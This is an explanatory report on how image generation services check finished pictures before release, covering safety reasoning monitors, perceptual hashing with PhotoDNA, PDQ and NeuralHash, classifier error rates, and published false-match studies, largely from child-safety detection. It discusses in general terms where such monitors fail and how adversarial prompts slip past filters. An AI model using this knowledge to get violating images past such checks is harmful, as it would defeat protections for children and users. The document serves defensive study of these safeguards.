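# Checking generated images before release: how reliable are perceptual hashes and image classifiers?

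## Where the output check sits in an image generation service

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, sometimes combined with a photograph from the user. Companies such as OpenAI and Runway run theirs as hosted services, which receive requests over the internet and generate images on the company's servers, so the company can inspect both the request and the result. A prompt filter checks the user's text or uploaded image before generation starts. Output-side detection checks the finished picture, usually before the user sees it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, can run it without either check.

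The techniques for inspecting pictures are older than image generators. Technology companies adopted them to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photographs that people upload and share, and most of the public evidence on how well they work comes from that use. An image generation service has a different task, which is to catch harmful pictures that its model has just made after the prompt filter let the request through. The difficulty depends partly on where in the service the check sits.

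### One request, start to finish

Suppose a service bans pictures of red bicycles, a toy rule that would need much the same checks as a serious one. A user uploads a photograph of her dog and asks for a picture of the dog beside a canal in Amsterdam on a rainy morning.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for one version of ChatGPT's image generator, a language model then compares the request with the company's policies, and the service refuses if the request appears to break them. The request involving the dog and the canal passes and reaches the image system, where a safety reasoning model (a language model that also takes in images, trained to judge requests and pictures against a written policy) checks the text and the photograph. OpenAI also analyses the two together, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary sentence can combine to produce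 a malicious edit.

Uploads also go through a scan for CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes comparing images with a library of known abuse material and running a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find uncatalogued material. McDowell's *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026) describes much the same two scans at Runway.

The image model draws the picture only at this point. The picture has the dog, the canal and the rain, and a red bicycle stands against the railing. The safety reasoning model checks this picture too, and if it detects a violation, the service withholds the picture.

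OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant material, then runs a slower reasoning model only on that material. For image generation, the slower model evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

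The last stage is a review of past conversations. For biological misuse, OpenAI runs automated reviews, backed by human reviewers, that include the image monitor's findings. The company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. These reviews cannot recall an image the user already has, but they can find a pattern across many requests that the service would not have blocked individually.

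The service checks the image even when the prompt has passed its filter, because the image can contain things the prompt did not mention. A fifteen-word prompt leaves nearly everything in a picture undecided, and the model fills in the rest from regularities in its training images. For example, it tends to add bicycles to a picture of a canal in Amsterdam. The prompt filter runs before the image is generated, so it cannot block these added details.

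A model can also combine concepts it learned separately. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists this among the field's open problems because two potentially harmless concepts can combine into a harmful picture. For example, a model trained without any pictures of red bicycles could still draw one, having learned "red" from fire engines and "bicycle" from blue bicycles. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) gives the same warning about CSAM. Cleaning the training data is therefore not enough to rule out harmful images. Kale and colleagues also note that people who set out to defeat safeguards disguise the harmful signals in their requests, and that text-to-image models are particularly vulnerable to this.

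In each of these cases, the image contains evidence that the prompt's text lacks, which is the reason for an output check. However, the input and output checks are not fully independent. In OpenAI's design, the same safety reasoning model handles inputs and outputs, so a weakness in how it applies a policy could affect both checks.

### Known images and new ones

Engineers can build a detector to check either whether a picture is already on a list or whether it looks like a banned kind of picture.

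Perceptual hashing checks whether a picture matches one on a list of known images. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. If inspectors confirm 5,000 photographs of red bicycles and store the code for each, those codes form a hash list. When a new picture arrives, the service computes its code and looks for a close one on the list. The match threshold sets how far apart two codes can be and still count as a match. OpenAI explains in its developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, that the method can recognise a known image even after someone has resized or compressed it. A service needs both hashing software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list, and not every supplier offers both. Lists of confirmed CSAM come from bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the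 American nonprofit that receives reports of such material.

A match is credible because someone has already examined the original picture. But a new picture that clearly shows a red bicycle produces no match unless it is on the list or closely resembles a picture that is.

An image classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an image is to belong to a banned category. It doesn't need a list of known images, so it can flag an image that no reviewer has seen before. OpenAI's general moderation model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI warns developers that this model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. Google's Content Safety API instead returns a priority for human review, with a higher priority meaning that the image is more likely to be CSAM.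 Both outputs are estimates, so someone has to decide how high a score or priority must be to act on it.

A service checking a newly generated picture relies almost entirely on a classifier or a safety reasoning model, because hash matching only finds images that are the same as, or close to, ones already on a list. ROOST, which makes free moderation software, writes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly created material "by definition, won't match any existing hash". That is slightly too strong for perceptual hashes, since a light edit of a listed photograph might stay close enough to match. NCMEC also keeps a list of AI-generated CSAM, so a service can recognise a generated image that investigators have already found when someone uploads it again. OpenAI and Runway both describe hash matching as a scan of what users upload, where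 it can stop them from editing a known image. OpenAI uses its reasoning model for the final check.

### Counting the errors

Any detector misses some banned images and flags some permitted ones. Suppose the service that bans pictures of bicycles generates 10,000 pictures in an hour, and someone then looks at every one of them, though no real service could arrange this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
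|---|---|---|---|
| Red bicycle | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No red bicycle | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of inspected images that are banned, 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. **Recall** is the share of banned images that the detector flags, 180 out of 200, or 90%. The other 10% is the **miss rate**. The **false positive rate** is the share of permitted images that the detector flags, 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. **Precision** is the share of flagged images that are truly banned, 180 out of 278, or about 65%.

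The false positive rate is the share of permitted pictures that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. People often confuse the two because both concern wrong flags. Here the detector flags only one permitted picture in a hundred, yet about a third of its flags are wrong. Precision also depends on the base rate. If fewer of the pictures showed red bicycles, a larger share of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

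A classifier with a lower flagging threshold will usually catch more bicycles but also wrongly flag more pictures of canals. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that organisations need published error rates to decide where to set the threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Precision would therefore roughly double, which is a real gain for reviewers. The comparison gives no figure for recall, however, so both tools could be missing about a tenth of the abusive images or about half of them.

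The banned pictures that reach an output check are the ones the prompt filter failed to prevent, and they may not resemble banned pictures in general. Some will be accidents, like the bicycle on the railing, and some will come from people who worked hard to get past the filter. A recall figure from a general collection of images may not hold for these pictures.

### What a flag sets off

A flag can lead to a block, a human review or a report, and each calls for a different degree of certainty.

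The service blocks a flagged image automatically, without needing an employee to look at it. If the flag is wrong, the user loses a harmless image, such as a picture of a dog. This is annoying but not serious, so a company can reasonably block images on fairly weak evidence.

McDowell writes that Runway staff manually review all flagged content. OpenAI says experts review content only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Reviewing only flagged content limits how much private material employees see and spares them some exposure to very disturbing images. It also means that nobody looks at what the classifier passed, so its misses go unnoticed.

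In the United States, reports go outside the company to NCMEC's CyberTipline. OpenAI says in its published child-safety figures that a report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child, and that NCMEC reviews reports and sends them to law enforcement. A mistaken report could put an innocent person under investigation, so Runway reports only what its staff have confirmed. ROOST notes that organisations can get free tools for detecting new CSAM only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it.

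Companies also act against accounts. In 2025 OpenAI said it banned and reported any user who tried to generate or upload CSAM. In November 2026 it added a more gradual response for people who use ChatGPT to look for such material. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI warns the user, directs them to help, removes the conversation, and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

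The number of reports a company files is not a reliable measure of how well its detection works. Runway made 516 reports in 2025, but a company may file several about one user or one image, and a service with a poor detector will file few however much abuse it hosts. ROOST similarly notes that the national totals reflect rates of detection and reporting, not the volume of abuse.

### Why CSAM supplies the evidence, and why testing is hard

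Thorn defines CSAM as an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, though AI-generated material is still a small share of the total. Possession is a crime in most countries. Companies set different rules for violent images, which may be journalism, and hateful ones, which may be satire. They agree far more about what to remove when it comes to CSAM, which has allowed many of them to share lists and report to a central body. According to Thorn, reports to NCMEC in 2023 contained over 100 million files of CSAM and other material related to child sexual exploitation.

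Public evidence on classifiers is thin. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for new CSAM are commercially available. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card giving its classifier's error rates and known weaknesses, which ROOST says was the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST has a stake in the classifier, since its review software launched with it built in. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that because other developers publish no cards, outsiders cannot tell whether their tools do better or worse than OpenAI's.

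Part of the reason is the law. Developers normally test a safeguard by red teaming, or attacking their own system to find its weak points. OpenAI states that red teaming a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. McDowell writes that Runway tests its models "to the extent legally permissible". Kale and colleagues add that no public benchmark exists and that most organisations have no lawful access to the material.

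The most obvious way to measure an output check is to send the generator thousands of difficult requests, collect every prohibited image it produces, and count how many the check stops. OpenAI has run tests of roughly this kind for categories such as violence and extremism. Across all categories, between 1% and 1.5% of deliberately difficult prompts still put a violating image on the screen. As OpenAI reads the law, no company in the United States may run this test for CSAM, because it would involve deliberately getting the generator to produce it.

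Researchers have to estimate indirectly how many illegal images an output check would stop. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on access-controlled data from NCMEC's past cases. Such a test can measure recall on archived material, but not on the images a particular generator might produce. Live traffic is more realistic, and reviewing the flagged images gives a fair idea of precision, but recall remains a guess unless someone also samples the unflagged images. Other researchers test the generator itself. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, announces a way to test models for harmful capabilities without generating any output. Such an audit can show that a model is able to produce illegal images, but it cannot measure how many of them an output check would stop, because it generates no images to check.

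## How perceptual hashing matches an image against a list

Perceptual hashing became the main tool against CSAM after technology companies failed at a harder task. In 2003 the US Attorney General asked them to propose a way to remove this material from their networks, and by 2008 they had not found one. Hany Farid, an image analysis specialist then at Dartmouth College, attended that year's meeting at Microsoft's invitation. *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), a statement to a US congressional committee, attributes the delay to a lack of will. However, the requirements under discussion were daunting.

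Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, read out four of the requirements in an interview with Farid. Software had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, classify at least 99% correctly, and not extract or share any identifiable content. Farid agreed that these terms were "set up to fail". They applied to recognising any CSAM, including pictures nobody had seen before, so a computer would have had to find a child in the picture and judge the child's age. Farid thought even one of these targets was impossible for that task, both in 2008 and in 2021.

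Ernie Allen, then the head of NCMEC, said at the meeting that its staff had already examined and confirmed millions of pictures and videos, and that the same ones kept circulating for years. Farid proposed the easier task of looking only for copies of those. *Robust Image Hashing* (Koon, Jakubowski and Moulin, 2000) had already described the basic idea, a code for images that survives compression and small distortions. Microsoft worked with Farid to develop PhotoDNA and deployed it on its own network in 2009.

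Some of the old targets looked less unrealistic for the narrower task of finding copies of listed pictures. The Washington Times (2010) reported Farid's early figures as a detection rate of about 98% and a false positive rate below one in a billion. These were a developer's own figures and applied only to that task.

### From photograph to match

Every design follows roughly the same steps. The example below is a smaller version of one in *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

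Suppose the hash list holds one photograph, of a lake with a bright sky above and a dark hill on the right. The software first standardises the picture by converting it to greyscale and shrinking it, so that a large original and a small copy start from nearly the same pixels. It then extracts features, in this case by dividing the picture into two rows of four squares and averaging the brightness of each on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. The averages are 210, 220, 215 and 120 in the top row, and 60, 90, 140 and 40 in the bottom row.

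The software turns these numbers into a code by comparing each square with the average of all eight, which is about 137. A brighter square gets a 1 and a darker square gets a 0. The lake becomes the eight-bit code 1110 0010, which goes on the list.

Later someone uploads a more compressed copy of the photograph. Compression has darkened one square from 140 to 134, just below the new average of about 136, so the copy's code is 1110 0000. The software measures the distance from this code to every code on the list, which here contains only one. The usual measure for codes made of ones and zeros is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. The copy is at distance 1 from the listed photograph. A picture of a kitchen with the code 0110 1101 is at distance 5.

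Finally, the service compares the distance with the match threshold. With a threshold of 0, it misses the copy, and with a threshold of 1, it catches the copy and ignores the kitchen. With a threshold of 2, it also flags a photograph of a white sheet hanging above a dark lawn, because that picture's code is 1111 0000. The match between the sheet and the lake is a natural collision, which occurs when two unaltered, different-looking pictures have hashes that match by chance.

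Eight bits allow only 256 different codes, and at a threshold of 2 the single listed photograph would match 37 of them, about one in seven. Real designs use much longer codes, partly for this reason. Whatever the code's length, the software compares whole pictures and does not identify the objects in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

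Cryptographic hashing, the standard way to check whether two files are identical, instead produces a completely unrelated code when a single pixel changes. The distance between two codes is therefore not useful, and a check can only test whether they are equal. This check would miss the compressed copy of the lake, even though a person could not tell it from the original. Services still use cryptographic hashes to find exact duplicates, where they produce practically no false matches.

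The length of the list also matters, because the software compares each picture with every entry and each comparison can produce a false match. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, studied a related use of these codes, looking up where a picture came from. They conclude that a service with millions of entries needs a rate of one false match in ten million comparisons, or lower. The rate should be lower, because at exactly one in ten million, a picture compared with a million entries would have nearly a one in ten chance of matching something by accident, assuming the comparisons are independent.

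### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

The best-known designs differ mainly in the features they extract.

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Microsoft and Dartmouth College, 2009 | Meta, released in 2019 | Apple, 2021 |
| Features | Changes of brightness within small squares | Broad patterns of light and dark | Output of a neural network |
| Length | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
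| Openness | Proprietary, method unpublished | Open source | Proprietary, partly documented |
| Distance used in research | Usually Euclidean | Hamming | Hamming, or exact equality |

Microsoft has never published how PhotoDNA works, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together a likely procedure from the fragments that its creators have made public. In this procedure, the software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four numbers, which record how strongly the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom. This gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255, each stored in eight bits, so the full hash is 1,152 bits long.

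Because the numbers describe changes in brightness, the code mostly captures edges. Steinebach computed the codes of nine drawings of plain shapes and found that a lighter and a darker version of the same shape had identical codes. Either the software adjusts the contrast of every picture first, or the edges in both versions were strong enough to reach the maximum of 255.

Researchers usually compare these codes by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Counting differing bits makes little sense here because 127 and 128 are neighbours but differ in all eight bits. If two codes differ by 3 in one place and 4 in another, and agree everywhere else, the Euclidean distance is 5. The largest possible distance between two PhotoDNA codes is 3,060. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*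 reports that earlier research recommended a match threshold between 150 and 175, but that Microsoft has disclosed neither the threshold nor the distance measure it uses. Error rates quoted for PhotoDNA are therefore based on an assumed threshold and distance measure.

Meta started work on PDQ as early as 2015 and later published the code. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes each step. The software reduces the picture to a greyscale square of 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of broad and fine wave patterns. It keeps a block of 16 by 16 values for the patterns that matter most to human vision and discards the rest, which is mainly fine detail. Each of the 256 values becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is not.

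The distance between two PDQ codes is again the number of bits that differ. The documentation for one PDQ program on pkg.go.dev, a directory of free software, repeats the recommendation that came with the original program to treat two codes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score. Ofcom explains that the score identifies pictures with few features, such as those with a large plain background, because their codes are more likely to match those of unrelated pictures.

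NeuralHash replaces the hand-designed features with a neural network. Apple trained the network to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures that look alike. A further calculation compresses each list into a 96-bit hash, keeping the hashes of similar pictures close together. Twenning and colleagues still class NeuralHash as a perceptual hash because Apple trained the network to compare pictures, not to recognise CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical hashes as matches in their tests, though they read Apple's documents as allowing close matches too. After strong criticism, Apple withdrew its plan to scan users' photographs with NeuralHash, but the software is still on Apple devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

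A million of these codes take up 144 megabytes in PhotoDNA's format, 32 in PDQ's and 12 in NeuralHash's. Any service with an ordinary server can store a list of that size, but getting the list is harder.

### Who keeps the lists

Perceptual hashing can detect images only after someone has decided which pictures belong on the list. Farid told Fairbrother that the list used to test PhotoDNA had 12 entries, and that human reviewers had checked every image on the original list three times. According to Farid in *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and has it removed, had more than a million hashes by 2021.

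NCMEC runs a platform for sharing such lists. Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* describes it as giving online services free access to hashes of material confirmed by NCMEC, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The platform offers PhotoDNA codes and two kinds of cryptographic hash, so a service can look for both exact and altered copies. It also has a separate list of images that NCMEC classes as exploitative.

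Outside CSAM there is much less to match against. In 2022 Ofcom counted one shared database for terrorism, run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and one for intimate images shared without consent, StopNCII, to which victims themselves contribute. It found no shared list for categories such as fraudulent advertisements or the promotion of illegal drugs, so a developer that bans those categories has no outside list to match generated images against.

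Companies also have to take the lists largely on trust. Possessing the original pictures is often illegal, so a service usually cannot check whether a code was included by mistake. Lists also cannot be converted from one design to another. A service that runs only PDQ cannot use PhotoDNA codes, and someone would need the original pictures to produce PDQ codes for them. An old design with a large list therefore has a considerable advantage over a newer design without one, regardless of which design is better.

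PhotoDNA has had that advantage for most of its existence. Microsoft licenses it for free, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel name Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among the services that use it. They also cite a 2023 European Commission report that more than 150 organisations used it. Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC's CyberTipline received in 2018. Services that search only for listed pictures will mostly report listed pictures, so this figure does not measure how much of the CSAM in circulation was already on a list.

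### What a list can catch at an image generator

Farid's shortcut of matching known images worked because the same pictures kept coming back, so it does not help with the new ones that an image generator makes. The Dartmouth's *research targets child pornography* (2010) reported that PhotoDNA, then a few weeks old, would search only for photographs already identified, not for new ones.

The toy rule against red bicycles shows why a bigger list does not solve the problem. In the picture of the dog beside the canal, the bicycle on the railing changes the brightness of only a few small areas. This barely brings the picture's code closer to those of the 5,000 bicycle photographs on the list, which have their own backgrounds and arrangements of light and dark. A million PDQ codes, each with its margin of 31 bits, would cover less than one part in 10^30 of the possible codes. The codes of real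 pictures cluster in a much smaller part of that range, so accidental matches are far more common than that. But accidental matches come from similar layouts, so they would occur about as often for canal pictures without a bicycle as for those with one.

Hashing is more useful on the pictures that users upload for editing, because one match may reveal many other pictures. Farid told Fairbrother that people who trade in CSAM tend to have hundreds or thousands of images, so a single listed picture can justify a search that turns up the unlisted ones. Similarly, an upload that matches a list gives the company that runs the generator a reason to examine everything else the user has made, including new pictures that hashing would have missed.

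A scan of the finished picture can still find a match if the output closely resembles a listed image. Suppose the photograph of the lake is on the list, and a user gets it past the upload check and asks for a small dark boat on the water. The boat lowers one square from 90 to 80, but the code stays at 1110 0010, so the edited picture matches as well as the original did. If the model redraws most of the scene, the result is effectively a new picture and probably won't match. A match also doesn't show whether the edit removed whatever got the original banned, so a service that blocks every match will also block edits that removed it, which is presumably what the service wants for CSAM.

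A model can produce a near-copy without any upload by reproducing one of its training images almost whole. A hash list can catch this only if the training image is on the list and the copy falls within the match threshold. If the developer had removed every listed image before training, the model would have none to copy, so this use of output hashing is mainly a safeguard against incomplete cleaning of the training data. Its value depends on how often the particular model copies its training images.

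Hash matching can also find generated pictures once NCMEC has added them to its list of AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI recommends that list to developers alongside the lists of known CSAM and exploitative content, and services must contact NCMEC's team for online providers to get access. Social networks and storage companies probably benefit most, since people upload existing files to them. For an image generator, the list helps with checking uploads but very little with checking outputs, because a new request will seldom reproduce an earlier picture.

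Such a list also has trouble keeping up with new material, because a person has to review each image before it is added. Farid said in 2021 that people were already creating abusive material faster than reviewers could vet it, and that was before image generators, which can make variations in seconds, were in wide use.

Current advice to companies does not always distinguish between known and new pictures. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a statement of minimum safety measures for online platforms, recommends that services which store, transmit or create images, including generative AI services, use "cryptographic hashing, perceptual hashing, and/or image classifiers". Hashing alone would be a reasonable start for a storage service, but a company running an image generator could also use only hashing and claim to follow the advice, even though the list would almost never contain the new pictures being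 checked.

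## Errors of hash matching on ordinary images

Hash matching is most useful to an image generation service for scanning uploads. Even when nobody is trying to fool it, this scanning can miss a copy of a listed picture or match a harmless picture to an unrelated entry. The best-known claim about false matches, one error in 50 billion, has reached both the US Congress and the European Commission.

### One in 50 billion of what?

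The figure of 1 in 50 billion began as a target among the requirements discussed in 2008. In 2019 Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA had "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", without explaining where the rate came from. The European Commission's report on the *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) then gave the rate as "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, quote that sentence and trace the number to Farid's testimony, which does not describe any test.

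EDRi (2024), a network of European digital rights groups, complained that nobody had verified the figure. It countered that PhotoDNA's users can force the tool to produce false matches. However, deliberately produced false matches are weak evidence of how often ordinary pictures match by chance.

Other organisations give different false positive rates for PhotoDNA. ICMEC, an international child-protection organisation, puts the likelihood at 1 in 10 billion in *PhotoDNA*. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC study that claimed fewer than one in a trillion, and suspects that this number mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. In September 2026, Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* noted that the trillion figure still had no published method. These rates differ by a factor of 100, which makes it doubtful that they all measure the same thing.

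An error rate of "one in 50 billion" could refer to comparisons or to pictures. With a list of a million entries, checking one picture takes a million comparisons. If the rate is per comparison, the software will wrongly flag about one picture in 50,000, which is a million times more often than if the rate is per picture.

Farid's testimony suggests that he meant one error in 50 billion pictures, rather than in 50 billion comparisons. He set the figure beside a Facebook classifier that got about one picture in ten wrong when telling broccoli from marijuana, and concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. That comparison makes sense only if both rates are per picture. But a per-picture rate that low would be extremely hard to test, because a tester would need 50 billion harmless pictures to expect even one error. That is about 50 days of uploads to Facebook at the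 billion a day that Farid cites. A test of 50 billion comparisons needs only 50,000 pictures and a list of a million hashes. If the figure came from a test, it was probably a rate per comparison.

### Two hundred thousand faces

In a study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the largest public test of false matches in PhotoDNA that this report discusses, and they also tested NeuralHash. They used CelebA, a public research collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and the same number of pictures from PASS, a collection without people. They chose faces because CSAM often contains them and because people keep many photos of faces on their phones.

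The researchers took NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA from leaked code. They treated both as black boxes, needing only to feed in pictures and collect the resulting hashes. The study also includes altered pictures, but all the results below come from unaltered ones.

The researchers compared the hashes of every pair of pictures in the same collection, then checked the matches by eye. A match was correct if the two pictures looked the same or nearly the same, including identical pictures, the same photograph with a different filter, and photographs with very similar poses. Any other match was a natural collision. The researchers counted doubtful cases as correct, which favours the software. The face collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that should have matched, so they could also estimate how many the software missed.

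For NeuralHash, only identical codes counted as matches. PhotoDNA codes were compared by Euclidean distance, with match thresholds of 150 and 175, the ends of the recommended range.

| | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, faces | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| False matches, no people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct matches, faces | 1,559 | 3,506 | 3,800 |
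| Near-duplicates missed | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |

The miss rates are the published figures. Rates calculated from the counts are slightly higher, most noticeably for NeuralHash (66.3%), but the difference is too small to matter.

Raising PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 found 294 more near-duplicates and added 31 false matches. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens after a match, but that is a large increase in false matches for a fairly small change in the threshold. The one false match at 150 was a pair of different-looking photographs at distance 144, so they would still have matched at a threshold slightly below 150.

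Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present these miss rates as contradicting earlier research, which reported that PhotoDNA found over 99% of copies at the same thresholds. It is unclear whether they do, because the two tests used different kinds of pairs. The earlier research made copies of a picture and checked whether they still matched the original, while the near-duplicates in the face collection include separate photographs with almost the same pose. A service might want to catch those too, but it uses a hash list mainly to find copies of the listed photograph. The published totals do not separate copies from similar poses, so 24.1% may considerably overstate the share of real copies PhotoDNA would miss.

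NeuralHash's 64.7% may not apply to Apple's system, which probably would not have required identical codes. Accepting similar codes would reduce misses and increase false matches, but the study did not measure by how much.

Apple replaced the NeuralHash files on its Mac computers around the end of 2023, without explanation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated their test on the new version and again found 12 false matches among the unaltered faces and none among the pictures without people.

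### The birthday calculation

NeuralHash produced twelve false matches among 200,000 pictures, although its code is long enough that even one should have been practically impossible.

The usual explanation is the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching. N people form N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs, so doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

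Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash, which gives each picture a 96-bit code, on the 197,970 faces left after they removed near-duplicates. These faces form about 19.6 billion pairs. NeuralHash produced its first false match after about 70,000 faces. In an ideal code, each bit would be like an independent coin toss, so two different pictures would get the same code with a probability of 1 in 2^96, or about 1 in 80 billion billion billion. One would then expect a match only after around 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion.

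Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express this as an equivalent hash size, the length of an ideal code that would produce the same number of false matches. An ideal n-bit code gives one false match per 2^n pairs. PhotoDNA at threshold 150 gave one false match in 19.6 billion (about 2^34.2) pairs, so its equivalent size is about 34 bits. At threshold 175 it gave 32 false matches, or one per 612 million pairs, which corresponds to about 29 bits. NeuralHash's 12 false matches correspond to about 31 bits. The abstract of an earlier version, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024), gives this last figure as 32 bits.

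The 1,152-bit code performed like a 34-bit one partly because its match threshold accepts close codes, as intended. Any design that does this loses some of its effective length. The eight-bit code for the photograph of the lake, for example, matched about one in seven of all possible codes at a threshold of 2, so it performed like an ideal code of less than three bits. A threshold does not explain NeuralHash's loss here, because the test accepted only identical codes.

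The equivalent size also helps predict what happens with more pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's predictions closely matched their own counts for PhotoDNA at thresholds of 175 and 220. This supports the calculation for larger collections of similar faces, but the same equivalent size may not apply to other kinds of pictures.

### From one comparison to one picture

A service can estimate its rate of false matches per picture by multiplying the rate per comparison by the number of entries in its list, as long as the result is small. With a list of a million entries, PhotoDNA's rate of one false match per 19.6 billion comparisons becomes about one per 20,000 pictures.

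NCMEC alone has shared over nine million hashes, according to Internet Policy Review. Some of these may be cryptographic hashes, which find only exact duplicates, so the last row of this table may be too pessimistic.

| | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per false match | 1.6 billion | 20 billion | 610 million |
| Face images wrongly flagged, list of 1 million | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 600 |
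| Face images wrongly flagged, list of 9 million | 1 in 180 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 70 |

These rates apply if both the uploads and the listed pictures resemble the celebrity portraits. A service that checked a million such uploads a day against a list of a million such pictures would get about 50 false matches a day at the stricter threshold and about 1,600 at the looser one.

The claim of one false match in 50 billion holds up rather well if it refers to comparisons at a threshold of 150. The measured rate of one in 20 billion is only two and a half times higher, and it comes from a single false match. If the true rate were one in 50 billion, a test of this size would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate on such faces runs from about one in 3.5 billion to one in 770 billion. The estimate of one face image in 20,000 is just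 as uncertain, and could be nearly six times too low or about forty times too high.

At threshold 175 the claim fails even as a rate per comparison. It predicts 0.4 false matches among these pairs, and there were 32.

If the claim of one error in 50 billion refers to pictures, it is wrong at both thresholds. With a list of a million entries, one face image in 20,000 is falsely matched, which is about 2.5 million times the claimed rate. To meet the claim with that list, PhotoDNA would have to make only one error in 50 million billion comparisons. Uncertainty about a single false match cannot close that gap, though different kinds of pictures might narrow it.

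Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate much larger false positive rates for a collection of 100 million faces: 0.51% for PhotoDNA at threshold 150, 16.1% at threshold 175, and 5.46% for NeuralHash. These rates are easy to misread. They are the share of faces that would match at least one other face in the collection. Every picture is compared with every other, so each is effectively checked against a list of 100 million entries.

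A service compares users' pictures with its list, not with each other. With a list of a million entries, each face has about a one in 20,000 (0.005%) chance of a false match at the stricter threshold. More uploads increase the total number of false matches but not the risk to each picture. A longer list does increase that risk, and the estimate of 0.51% would be about right for a list of 100 million similar faces, which is about eleven times as many entries as the nine million hashes that NCMEC has shared.

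The study's conclusion nevertheless compares false positive rates of between one in a thousand and more than one in ten with the claimed one in 50 billion. The claimed rate had no stated unit, so some mismatch was hard to avoid. But the comparison makes the gap look larger than it would for a service with a list of a million entries, and the calculation per picture is enough to damage the claim without it.

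### Why faces match more often

A portrait usually has a face in the middle, with hair above and shoulders below, so most portraits would have similar patterns of light and dark in the eight-square code used for the lake. Several of the eight bits would be the same for nearly every portrait and would do little to tell one from another.

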